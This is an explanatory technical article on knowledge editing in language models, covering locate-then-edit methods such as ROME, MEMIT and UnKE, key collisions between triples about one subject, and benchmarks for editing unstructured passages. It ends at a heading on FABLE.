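# Editing long-form knowledge in language models: placing the edit, testing whether it generalises, and finding what it leaves behind

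## What a knowledge edit is and how its success is described

Knowledge editing means changing a trained language model's answers about particular facts without retraining it. A model learns facts from its training text, and some of those facts go out of date, as when a company changes owners or a country elects a new president. Retraining a large model for each change is far too expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to alter a small part of the model so that it gives the new answer about the fact and otherwise behaves as before. A single change of this kind is called a knowledge edit.

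Most early methods take the new fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, location, Seattle). Real updates seldom come in that form. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, give the example of a company takeover. The announcement is likely to be a passage that states the new parent company, the incoming chief executive and the new reporting structure. An edit that takes free text like this as its new knowledge is called an unstructured edit. The edited model may be able to recite the passage word for word, but that doesn't show that it knows what the passage says.

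### How a transformer handles a fact

Nearly all of the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state, and each layer updates it by addition:

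$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$. The term $a_i^{l}$ comes from attention, which brings in information only from the current and earlier tokens. The term $m_i^{l}$ comes from the MLP layer, a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time. The model uses the last token's state at the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", it should put most of the probability on "Seattle". For this to happen, information tied to "Space Needle" has to reach the last token.

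Editing methods mostly target the MLP, which consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. They treat the second matrix, $W$, as an associative memory, an idea that dates from the 1970s. On this view, the input vector to $W$ is a key that encodes the subject, and the output vector is a value that encodes properties of the subject. A matrix holding many facts satisfies $Wk_i \approx v_i$ for many key-value pairs at once. Changing a fact means changing the value that one key retrieves without changing what the other keys retrieve. This is a working hypothesis, and some researchers, including Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) in *Everything Is Editable*, reject the idea that facts sit in particular MLP layers.

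### Changing one triple

The best-known methods, called locate-then-edit, pick a token and a layer, compute the vector the model should have there, and change weights to produce it. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) established this approach. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) illustrate it with an edit that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

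The first step in ROME is to choose where to make the edit. ROME uses the last token of the subject, here the end of "Needle", and a single MLP layer in the middle of the stack. This choice is based on causal tracing, an experiment in which researchers corrupt the subject with noise, restore one hidden state at a time, and measure how far the right answer recovers. The default for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, is layer 6, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). The vector that enters $W$ at this token and layer is the key $k_*$. It varies somewhat with the text before the subject, so ROME averages it over 50 random prefixes of two to ten tokens.

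The next step is to find the value, a vector $v_*$ that would make the model complete the sentence with "Paris" if the MLP output it at the end of "Needle". The search uses gradient descent, the procedure of small repeated corrections that trains neural networks, but no weights change at this stage. It also penalises any shift in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", which helps the model keep treating the Space Needle as the same kind of thing after the edit moves it to Paris.

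What remains is to find weights that produce $v_*$ from $k_*$ and disturb the rest of the memory as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in the memory and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME minimises $\lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert$ subject to $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, and the solution has a closed form:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

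$W$ is the old matrix and $\hat{W}$ the new one. The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the gap between the wanted value and the one the old weights return. $C = KK^{T}$ summarises which directions the existing keys occupy. Nobody can list those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The factor $C^{-1}$ steers the change away from directions that are common among ordinary keys, which limits the damage to other facts.

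ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, built on it, writes thousands together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) locates the main mathematical difference in the constraint: ROME requires the new key to retrieve the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT only makes the error small, and weighs it against errors on the old facts. With $n$ old associations and $u$ new ones, it looks for

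$$W_1 = \arg\min_{\hat{W}} \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \hat{W}k_i - m_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{i=n+1}^{n+u} \lVert \hat{W}k_i - m_i \rVert^2 \right)$$

where $m_i$ is the value that belongs to key $k_i$. The derivation assumes that pretraining left the old weights $W_0$ at the minimum of the first sum. If so, they satisfy $W_0K_0K_0^{T} = M_0K_0^{T}$, with the old keys and values as the columns of $K_0$ and $M_0$. Writing $W_1 = W_0 + \Delta$ and subtracting this equation from the corresponding one for the full sum leaves an expression for the weight change alone:

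$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0K_1$$

$K_1$ holds the new keys and $M_1$ holds the values they should retrieve, so $R$ is the error of the old weights on the new facts. $C_0$ stands for $K_0K_0^{T}$. In practice, it is an average over sampled inputs multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, typically 15,000. A larger $\lambda$ gives the old facts more weight.

MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It uses gradient descent to find a target hidden state for layer 8, then edits the layers from the bottom up. The edit to layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the current hidden state and the target, the edit to layer 4 closes a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. Since changing one layer alters the input to all the layers above it, MEMIT recomputes the hidden states after every step. In a test with 10,000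 facts on GPT-J, the edited model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% when ROME edited the same facts one after another.

MEMIT's formula can still introduce small errors in old facts to fit the new ones. *AlphaEdit* (2024) prevents this for the stored keys by confining the update to their null space, the set of directions in which a change has no effect on them. This means $\Delta K_0 = 0$, so $(W_0 + \Delta)K_0 = W_0K_0$ and every stored key still retrieves the same value. The protection is limited by how well the sampled keys represent $K_0$.

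*MEMIT-Merge* (2025) explains that the key in these methods depends only on the subject and the text before it. Two triples about the same person therefore have nearly the same key but need different values. No matrix can return both, so the least-squares solution falls between them. This matters a good deal when the new knowledge is a paragraph, because a paragraph about one person, split into triples, consists largely of such cases.

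### Efficacy, paraphrase, locality and portability

The minimum requirement for a successful edit is efficacy, which means that the model gives the new answer to the prompt used to make the edit. Paraphrase generalisation means that the model also gives that answer when the prompt is reworded. Locality, which the ROME and MEMIT papers call specificity, is the degree to which unrelated knowledge and abilities stay the same.

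Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to measure all three. It contains 21,919 false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability. An edit counts as effective if the new object becomes more probable than the true one. The locality test uses neighbours, which are subjects for which the old answer is correct and should not change. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, as percentages of cases.

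| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on weight change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND (a second network predicts the weight change) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The four methods differ little in efficacy but more in the other two columns, and the generated text gives examples of these differences. The researchers inserted the false statement that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After fine-tuning with the weight limit, the model wrote that Curie developed vaccines in reply to one prompt and that he discovered radium in reply to another, so the edit held for only some wordings. After MEND, the model also wrote that Robert Millikan, another physicist, worked in medicine, although the edit was not about him.

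The choice of neighbours affects whether a locality test detects damage. On zsRE, an older question-answering test that draws its unrelated facts from a wide pool, every method's locality score stayed within about a point of the unedited model's. Meng and colleagues conclude that such a test is insensitive, because edits tend to damage facts about closely related subjects. Many later studies also use MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to check general ability.

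Portability measures whether an edited model also gets right what follows from the new fact. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also say that it is in France. Portability is much harder to achieve than efficacy. Deng and colleagues report results on recent Wikidata facts from KnowEdit, a collection of editing tests, where ROME succeeds on 97.2% of the edits themselves but scores only 55.3 on portability. MEMIT's figures are almost the same. Even simple reversals can fail. ROME stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement with Seattle as its subject, so changing both takes two edits.

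### From a triple to a passage

With a triple, a tester can compare the probabilities of two short answers. A passage has no such pair, so testers usually start by comparing the model's whole output with the passage. ROUGE-L scores the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. BERTScore measures similarity in meaning by comparing vector representations of the texts instead of their exact words. A model that only recites the passage can do well on either measure.

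Two test sets from 2024 recur in this work. Deng and colleagues introduced UnKEBench, which contains 1,000 counterfactual texts. Each text comes with a question that it answers, a paraphrase of that question, and several short questions about single facts. AKEW gives the same updates both as triples and as free text, with texts of up to 156 tokens according to *AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025).

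One UnKEBench passage describes Elvin Penner as a well-known songwriter who has written hits for popular artists such as Taylor Swift and Ed Sheeran. It then describes a *Rolling Stone* interview in which Penner talks about the creative process and drawing on personal experience, adds that Penner has written songs since adolescence, and ends by mentioning a Grammy for Song of the Year. Because UnKEBench's texts are counterfactual, a model is unlikely to have learned these statements in pretraining, so a correct answer is good evidence that the edit supplied it.

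A successful edit with this passage should let the model do four things:

- Recite it. Given the editing query (the question or instruction that accompanied the passage during the edit) or a rewording of it, the model reproduces the content of the passage.
- Answer one question about it. Asked which popular artists Penner has written hits for, the model names Taylor Swift and Ed Sheeran, and stops there. Liu and colleagues put this question to edited copies of Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model. The copy edited with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices, recited the passage from its first sentence. The AlphaEdit copy named Ariana Grande and Taylor Swift.
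- Reason from it. Asked whether Penner has written for an English singer, the model has to join the new fact to something it already knew about Ed Sheeran. If a second edit changed Sheeran's birthplace, a question about where Penner's singers were born would depend on both edits, which is a test of composition.
- Leave other songwriters alone. A question about someone else who writes for Taylor Swift should get the answer it got before the edit, with no Grammy or *Rolling Stone* interview carried over from Penner.

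## Stating the edit: triples, a question with a passage, or plain text

Before an editor can change any weights, someone has to choose what form to give it the Penner passage in. They can turn the passage into triples and edit each one, pair the whole passage with a question and edit the model until it answers with the passage, or train on the passage as plain text without a question. Each form loses or hides different information, which leaves the edited model unable to answer some questions.

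### What triples leave out

The fact that Penner wrote hits for Taylor Swift fits easily into a triple. The part of the passage where Penner tells *Rolling Stone* about drawing on personal experience fits badly, because it reports what someone said on a particular occasion. Dates, causes and the order of events also fit badly, for the same reason.

In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) give an example of the damage done by reducing text to triples. They had GPT-3.5 write a short story about the musician Toko Yasuda, who plays the violin professionally until 2023, discovers the piano in 2024 and prepares a solo concert for 2025. GPT-3.5 also turned the story into four triples, which cover the discovery, the lessons, the practice and the concert. They omit the violin, although one of the test questions is what Yasuda played until 2023. Two of the triples also needed a fourth field for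 a date.

Extracting triples can also lose references to earlier sentences. In *AKEW*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT extract triples from a paragraph stating that the series *Nova* premiered on the History channel, but the extracted triple identifies the channel only as "the network". Cutting a text into single sentences carries the same risk. When Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on separate sentences in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, recall of the facts at the start of the text became much worse. They suggest that the model could no longer link "he" or "it" to the right person or thing.

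### Why triples about one subject collide

Even a complete list of triples causes trouble for MEMIT and its relatives. Consider four facts from the Penner passage, written as sentences that a MEMIT user might supply:

- Elvin Penner's occupation is songwriter.
- Elvin Penner's interviewer is *Rolling Stone*.
- Elvin Penner's client is Taylor Swift.
- Elvin Penner's client is Ed Sheeran.

All four sentences begin with the subject, so they share one key $k$ at the end of "Penner", but each needs its own value.

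MEMIT's update formula shows what happens next. With $u$ copies of one key, it reduces to

$$(W_0+\Delta)k = W_0k + \frac{us}{1+us}\,(\bar{v} - W_0k), \qquad s = k^{T}C_0^{-1}k$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average of the wanted values. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the edit moves the output from the old value towards the average and never to any one of the four. There is no reason why the average of a vector for "songwriter" and a vector for "Rolling Stone" should make the model produce either answer.

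*MEMIT-Merge* tests this with 100 counterfactual statements built from Wikidata relations. In one version, every statement is about John Smith. In the other, the relations and objects are the same, but each statement is about a different person. Batch size barely affects MEMIT's success rate when the people differ, but when every edit is about John Smith, the rate drops sharply once a batch contains two edits and is below 50% at ten. When all 100 edits are made in one batch, Llama-3-8B gives the new answer 99% of the time for different people and 38% for John Smith.

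Fine-tuning one layer of the same model scores 67% on the John Smith facts and 73% on facts about different people, so the John Smith facts aren't simply harder to learn. The wording of the edit also matters, as the explanation predicts. "The name of the father of John Smith is Bob" puts the relation before the subject, so the keys are no longer identical. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, this raises the average distance between keys from 0 to 10.5, compared with about 26 for different people, and more edits succeed.

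The remedy in *MEMIT-Merge* is to stop asking one key for several values. Given a subject $x$ with relations $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and new objects $o_1, \dots, o_n$, it searches for a single value that makes all the objects likely:

$$v_{\text{merged}} = \arg\max_{z}\ \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(o_j \mid x, r_j;\ z)$$

where $z$ is the vector that the MLP outputs at the end of the subject.

This can work because the model processes the relation after the subject, so later layers can still select the property the prompt specifies. In the 100-edit test, it raises success on John Smith from 38% to 71% on Llama-3-8B and from 27% to 51% on GPT-J. These gains are large but still leave both models far below the 99% or 100% they reach with different people.

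Merging also can't help with the two client sentences, which share a relation as well as a subject and so have the same prompt. The probabilities of "Taylor Swift" and "Ed Sheeran" after that prompt can't add up to more than one, so the search can at best give each of them half. A single triple with both singers as its object would avoid this, but whoever extracts the triples has to think of it.

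### Comparing triples with free text

Wu and colleagues designed AKEW to measure how much the form of an edit matters. Each update comes in three forms: a single triple, a text containing the same fact, and the full set of triples that ChatGPT extracts from that text. The test question is about the original fact in all three cases. Two of the three datasets contain counterfactual updates, for which ChatGPT wrote the texts. The third, WikiUpdate, uses real changes since April 2021, such as a new British prime minister, with text from Wikipedia. Its texts are on average more than twice as long as the counterfactual ones and yield about 14 triples each, compared with about six.

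The table gives the percentage of successful edits on GPT-J. ROME and MEMIT have no results for free text because they require a subject, a relation and an object. IKE puts the new information in the prompt instead of changing the weights.

| Method | CounterFact: clean triple | Text | Extracted triples | WikiUpdate: clean triple | Text | Extracted triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.7 | 2.7 | 21.0 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
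| LoRA | 86.0 | 17.9 | 21.2 | 91.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| ROME | 99.6 | – | 16.7 | 99.6 | – | 2.3 |
| MEMIT | 99.5 | – | 16.3 | 99.8 | – | 2.3 |
| IKE | 89.6 | 74.2 | 47.1 | 99.1 | 76.1 | 29.4 |

An editor that looks almost perfect on clean triples can therefore fail on most edits when the triples are extracted from a text. Poor extraction explains only a small part of this. Wu and colleagues examined 100 of MEMIT's failures on extracted triples from CounterFact and attributed 22 to the triples, because 14 sets lacked the needed fact and 8 were ambiguous. In the other 78, the edit itself failed, and the model gave the old answer in 19 cases and an irrelevant one in 59.

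In one example, ChatGPT correctly extracted the new fact that the mathematician Eli Maor was born and raised in Portsmouth, but the edited model still gave the old answer, "Israel". All six triples in that edit have Maor as their subject, and keys collide when triples share a subject. IKE has no such keys, yet it also does worse with extracted triples than with the text. Wu and colleagues attribute this to retrieval. For example, when asked who heads the British government, IKE may retrieve the triple with Rishi Sunak's date of birth.

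In AKEW, fine-tuning and LoRA also do badly on free text, so the results give little reason to prefer text for methods that change weights. Zhou and colleagues found more support for text when they compared fine-tuning on the whole passage with AlphaEdit-D, which splits the passage into triples and applies AlphaEdit to them. Their questions cover facts throughout the passage, and the scores below are ROUGE-L F1 for the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B.

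| Method | AKEW, unfinished sentences | AKEW, ordinary questions | UnKEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 17.58 | 36.67 | 17.49 |
| AlphaEdit-D | 34.65 | 40.06 | 31.57 |
| LoRA on the text | 46.64 | 40.96 | 23.66 |
| Fine-tuning on the text | 51.75 | 42.76 | 36.00 |

Zhou and colleagues gave AlphaEdit-D an advantage by assuming perfect extraction and making the triples directly from the test questions, so the editor received exactly the facts being tested. It still scored 34.65 on the unfinished sentences, compared with 51.75 for fine-tuning.

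That gap is partly due to the test. The unfinished sentences stay close to the wording of the passage, which helps a model trained on it. With ordinary questions about the same facts, the gap shrinks to less than three points, and on UnKEBench AlphaEdit-D beats LoRA. But for the base version of Llama3-8B, which has had no instruction tuning, fine-tuning leads on UnKEBench by 54.55 to 33.59.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the form of the edit, because AlphaEdit-D and fine-tuning change the weights in different ways. AlphaEdit inherits the key conflict, and an editor without it might perform better with the same triples. The contrast with AKEW probably has several causes. ROUGE-L gives partial credit, while AKEW counts an edit as right or wrong, and Zhou and colleagues chose the layer on which fine-tuning worked best. Fine-tuning on text also has its own weakness, since the model recalls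 later facts poorly without the text before them.

### What decomposition is good for

A list of separate facts is still useful for checking an edit, because a tester can ask about each fact and see which ones the model missed. A single score for a recited passage doesn't show this. Liu, Dong and colleagues, for example, break a model's long answer into small claims and have another model check each claim against the passage. The editor doesn't need triples for this and can train on the full text.

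Triples also don't specify what else should change, a problem EVEDIT addresses. Suppose an edit places the Space Needle in Paris. The model already encodes that the Space Needle is in the United States and that Paris is in France. The edit is compatible with either fact, but not with both. People naturally assume that the tower moved to France, but the triple could also refer to a Paris in the United States, such as Paris, Texas.

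Liu, Yu and colleagues make this precise with two definitions. The deduction anchor $A$ is the old knowledge that an editor holds fixed. The editing boundary is everything that follows logically from the anchor and the edit $E$ together, written $B(A \cup E)$. If $K$ is what the model held before, the edit should remove whatever contradicts the boundary, then add the new fact and its consequences:

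$$K^{D} = \{p \in K \mid \neg p \in B(A \cup E)\}, \qquad K' = B\big((K \setminus K^{D}) \cup E\big)$$

With an empty anchor, neither belief about the Space Needle contradicts the edit by itself, so both remain and the result is inconsistent. An anchor containing everything the edit doesn't directly contradict also fails, because it includes both beliefs. Someone has to choose which belief to keep, and a triple alone gives no basis for choosing.

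EVEDIT replaces the triple with a short description of an event. A report that engineers dismantled the tower and shipped it to France would settle the question. GPT-3.5 wrote such descriptions for the roughly 15,000 CounterFact edits that remained after impossible ones were removed. Llama 2 was generally more certain of its answers when the prompt described the event than when it only stated the fact. Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a vague description still leaves some questions open.

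Getting an event into the weights is harder. In question answering with one event at a time, an automatic scorer rated the unedited model's consistency with the event at 0.347. Splitting the event into triples and applying ROME or MEMIT left this score almost unchanged, at 0.344 and 0.342, and made the writing less natural. Putting the event in the prompt raised the score to 0.739.

Their own method, Self-Edit, has the unedited model write questions about the event and answer them from the event text. Fine-tuning then trains the model to respond to each question by reciting the event before giving the answer. With 100 events edited at once, consistency reached 0.517, compared with 0.322 for fine-tuning on the event text alone. This is good evidence that many questions per passage help. But the model may be taking its answer from the recitation, even though the recitation was removed for scoring.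 It also remained poor at recognising questions that the event text doesn't answer, with an F1 score of about 0.31.

### Choosing the question, or leaving it out

Most editors built for passages use one question instead of many, with the passage as its answer. Deng and colleagues adopted this format because free text often has no single subject to locate, and older editors do much worse without one. The question gives the editor a fixed place to make the edit.

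The drawback is that a single question may cover only part of the passage. For example, UnKEBench pairs a passage about John Grisham's novel *The Firm* with a question about the book's genre and plot. The passage also gives the book's author and publication date, which the question doesn't ask about. Zhou and colleagues edited Llama3-8B with the datasets' own questions, using AnyEdit and Deng and colleagues' UnKE, then tested single facts with AKEW's unfinished sentences. UnKE scored 19.24 and AnyEdit 19.66, barely above the unedited model's 17.58. Models edited with either method can reproduce a passage when given the editing query, so the edit probably ties the facts to that query.

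Training on plain text needs no query, but it also gives no sign of which facts matter. Ordinary next-token training gives every token the same weight, so each token in the phrase about Penner being well known in the music industry counts as much as each token in the singers' names. Likewise, a fact the model already knew counts as much as the one that changed.

Liu, Dong and colleagues study a case between these two, which they call the untargeted regime. The passage still comes with a request, but always in the form "Introduce X", where X is the topic. For the Grisham passage, it is "Introduce the novel The Firm by John Grisham." They argue that this is closer to practice because someone submitting an update may want to name its topic without listing every fact that changed.

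In another of their examples, the intended update is that the football manager Fernando Santos is a citizen of the United Kingdom. The passage also mentions his birth in Lisbon, a coaching career across Europe and a period at a London football academy. The prompt, "Introduce Fernando Santos", doesn't indicate that citizenship is the intended update, so the edited model has to be able to answer questions about any of these facts. None of the seven existing editors that Liu, Dong and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5-7B achieved this reliably. The best of them got 53% of the questions about single facts right on UnKEBench, largely by reciting the whole passage.

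## Choosing which layers to change

ROME and MEMIT both edit layers in the first third of GPT-J's 28. Meng and colleagues chose this region because restoring the MLP outputs of early and middle layers during causal tracing did the most, on average, to recover the right answer. They took this to mean that those layers store facts about the subject. Someone who accepts this interpretation will change only a few MLP matrices, even for a long passage, while someone who rejects it has reason to retrain other parts of the model.

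### Do edits work best where tracing finds the fact?

If early MLP layers hold the facts, an edit should succeed most at the layer where tracing finds the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tests this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. The experiment first measures how strongly tracing points to each layer:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p(o \mid \tilde{s}, r, v) - p(o \mid \tilde{s}, r)}{p(o \mid s, r) - p(o \mid \tilde{s}, r)}$$

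Here $o$ is the right answer, $s$ the subject, $r$ the relation, $\tilde{s}$ the subject corrupted with noise, and $v$ the restored hidden states. A value of 1 means that restoring $v$ fully recovers the probability of the right answer. The experiment then edits the fact with ROME at the same layer and measures the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

The two measurements were almost unrelated. The correlation was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The layer ROME edited explains 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raises this only to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so its poor results there, rather than a delicate choice among layers, probably account for much of the 94.7%.

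This may be because inserting a new fact is a different task from recovering an old one. The researchers therefore also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer when the subject was corrupted, which is nearly the same task as tracing. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact when the prompt is reworded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it places the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording.

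Deng and colleagues extended the question to passages. They used MEMIT to edit five adjacent layers at a time and varied where the block started. Neither the success rate on CounterFact's triples nor the BERTScore on UnKEBench's passages changed much. They concluded that a model's knowledge is spread across the network and designed their own editor, UnKE, on that assumption.

### What flat results can show

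That conclusion is stronger than the evidence from the experiment supports. Even if everything a model encodes about the Space Needle's location entered at layer 5, an edit at layer 12 could add a vector strong enough to outweigh it, so editing either layer could make the model answer "Paris". Edits could therefore succeed equally well at many layers whether the fact is stored in one place or in many. Their equal success does show that successful editing is a poor guide to where the fact was stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* puts this cautiously: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

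The result for passages is also weak because MEMIT recites them badly even at its usual layers. In Deng and colleagues' main experiment, its BERTScore on UnKEBench was 75.90. BERTScore gives credit for text on the right topic, which an unedited model can already write. *FABLE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.83 for unedited Llama3-8B on the same passages. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but MEMIT gains so little at its usual layers that its score has little room to fall at others.

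An intervention can succeed without showing where a model represents a behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had picked out 16 of these heads as the place where the model represents truth. With that method's own interventions, the chosen heads worked far better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible intervention at each set of heads, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones. When they intervened on single heads, five of 24 drawn at random matched fine-tuning of the whole model. The study concerns truthfulness and attention heads rather than facts about a subject and MLP layers, but it undermines the same inference from a successful edit to a location.

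Experiments that leave the weights alone give better evidence on where recall happens. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, ask which layers must process a name before the model can answer a question about it. In their worked example, the prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They run the model on the same prompt about Bill Gates and save its hidden states. Then they let only a few layers process Merkel's name and fill in the rest with the states saved for Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the layers they bypassed.

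In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. For most facts, at least one other set of layers also worked, usually longer and deeper. This fits the idea that knowledge is spread across layers much better than the MEMIT test does. However, a layer can be necessary without storing anything, because it may only convert a vector into a form that later layers can use. Hochman and colleagues suggest that editing works by intervening at such a necessary step, wherever the fact is stored.

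Some recent evidence does point to early MLP layers. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports single MLP neurons, mostly in early layers, that respond to one person or thing. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing such a neuron removed the model's recall about that entity and left recall about others intact, though the causal effects varied between model families. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats causal tracing on four models, some of which generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In all four, tracing again finds an early-to-middle MLP site at the last token of the subject, along with a later site where attention dominates. Early MLP layers clearly matter for facts about a named subject. The evidence against them concerns the stronger claim that a given fact sits in one layer and that an editor has to change that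 layer to change the fact.

### UnKE: retraining one whole layer

UnKE treats layers 1 to 7 as a key generator, which turns the question into a vector, and the layers above as a value generator, which turns that vector into an answer. "Key" has a broader meaning here than in ROME. It is the hidden state of the question's last token after layer 7, so it reflects attention as well as MLP layers and can draw on every word of the question.

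The edit has two steps. The first is a search for a better key, much like ROME's search for a value. Let $q$ be the question, $a$ the whole passage, and $h_n$ the hidden state of the last of the question's $n$ tokens at layer 7. Gradient descent looks for a vector $\delta$ that makes the passage as likely as possible when the model uses $h_n + \delta$ in place of $h_n$:

$$k^* = h_n + \delta, \qquad \delta = \arg\min_{\delta}\; -\log P(a \mid q;\; h_n \to h_n + \delta)$$

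If layer 7 later produces $k^*$ without help, the unchanged layers above will turn it into the passage.

The second step trains layer 7 to do so. MEMIT can solve for its update with a formula because it changes only one matrix in each layer it edits, and a matrix acts linearly on its input. A whole transformer layer is nonlinear, so UnKE uses 50 steps of gradient descent instead. Write $f_\theta$ for the output of layer 7 with weights $\theta$, taken at the last token of whatever text it receives. For $u$ questions edited together, the training minimises

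$$\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \lVert f_\theta(t^i_{\le p}) - k^i_{t,p} \rVert^2}_{\text{preservation}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{u}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1} \lVert f_\theta(q^i_{\le j}) - k^i_{q,j} \rVert^2}_{\text{causal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{u} \lVert f_\theta(q^i_{\le n}) - k^{*}_i \rVert^2}_{\text{learning}}$$

The preservation loss keeps layer 7's output on $C$ ordinary texts $t^i$, each $P$ tokens long, close to its old values $k_{t,p}$. UnKE draws 20 such texts at each step from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. The causal loss also keeps the layer's output close to its old values, but for every token of the editing query except the last. Only the learning loss trains the layer to produce a new value, by moving the last token's state toward $k^*$.

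The table gives UnKEBench results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the original question and the second for a paraphrase. FActScore here grades the answers to short questions about single facts in the passage.

| Method | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of layer 7 | 11.63 / 10.16 | 7.26 / 6.53 | 15.69 |
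| ROME | 76.52 / 74.29 | 45.05 / 39.06 | 24.44 |
| MEMIT | 75.90 / 74.46 | 40.96 / 38.81 | 26.39 |
| LoRA | 88.05 / 84.62 | 85.09 / 85.33 | 34.49 |
| UnKE | 99.61 / 93.09 | 98.73 / 77.70 | 42.49 |
| Passage in the prompt, no edit | 86.82 / 85.23 | 39.37 / 35.78 | 94.60 |

UnKE makes the model recite the edited passage almost perfectly. One passage describes Charles Strachey as a Liberal member of Parliament for Nottingham from 1868 to 1874. After the UnKE edit, the model reproduced the text almost word for word. After the ROME edit, it wrote that Strachey had played a key role in passing the Reform Act of 1832, which the passage never mentions.

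Yet the same UnKE-edited model scores only 42.49 on questions about single facts. The unedited model scores 94.60 on the same questions with the passage in its prompt, so the passage is enough to answer them. Deng and colleagues call this comparison "cheating" because the model's weights haven't changed, but it is still a good measure of what a model can answer when it has the passage's content available. UnKE reaches less than half that score. Its recitation also depends somewhat on how the question is worded. On paraphrased questions, its ROUGE-L is 77.70, below LoRA's 85.33.

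### How much the wider edit contributes

Deng and colleagues removed parts of UnKE one at a time to see what each contributes.

| Version of UnKE | BERTScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.61 / 93.09 | 42.49 |
| Trains only the MLP of layer 7 | 95.43 / 87.87 | 37.98 |
| Trains only the attention of layer 7 | 92.66 / 81.62 | 31.01 |
| No preservation loss | 99.00 / 94.94 | 38.74 |
| No causal loss | 21.19 / 26.27 | 16.77 |
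| Neither of these losses | 9.32 / 9.79 | 6.27 |

Training attention and MLP together works better than training either alone, which Deng and colleagues take as support for non-local storage, but the differences are fairly small. When UnKE trains only the MLP of a single layer, it still scores 95.43 on the original questions, about 20 points above MEMIT, which changes MLP matrices in five layers. Most of UnKE's advantage in recitation must therefore come from something other than attention. Likely sources are its training of the full MLP by gradient descent and its use of the last token of the question.

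The causal loss matters far more than the choice of module. Without it, BERTScore falls to 21.19, probably because the search for $k^*$ assumes that the question's other tokens keep their old hidden states. If training layer 7 shifts those states, the layers above receive $k^*$ alongside hidden states that the search never tested it with.

Depth matters too, despite the flat curve for MEMIT that motivated the method. With the split anywhere from layer 5 to 10, BERTScore on the original questions stays above 95 and FActScore between 39 and 43. At layer 12, these scores fall to 87.47 and 22.78. Deng and colleagues suggest that by this depth the last token's state already holds the answer the model will give, which makes it hard to replace. So a method for passages can fail at the wrong layer even if many layers could hold a new triple, and the damage is greatest for single facts.

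### FABLE: facts in one place, the passage in another

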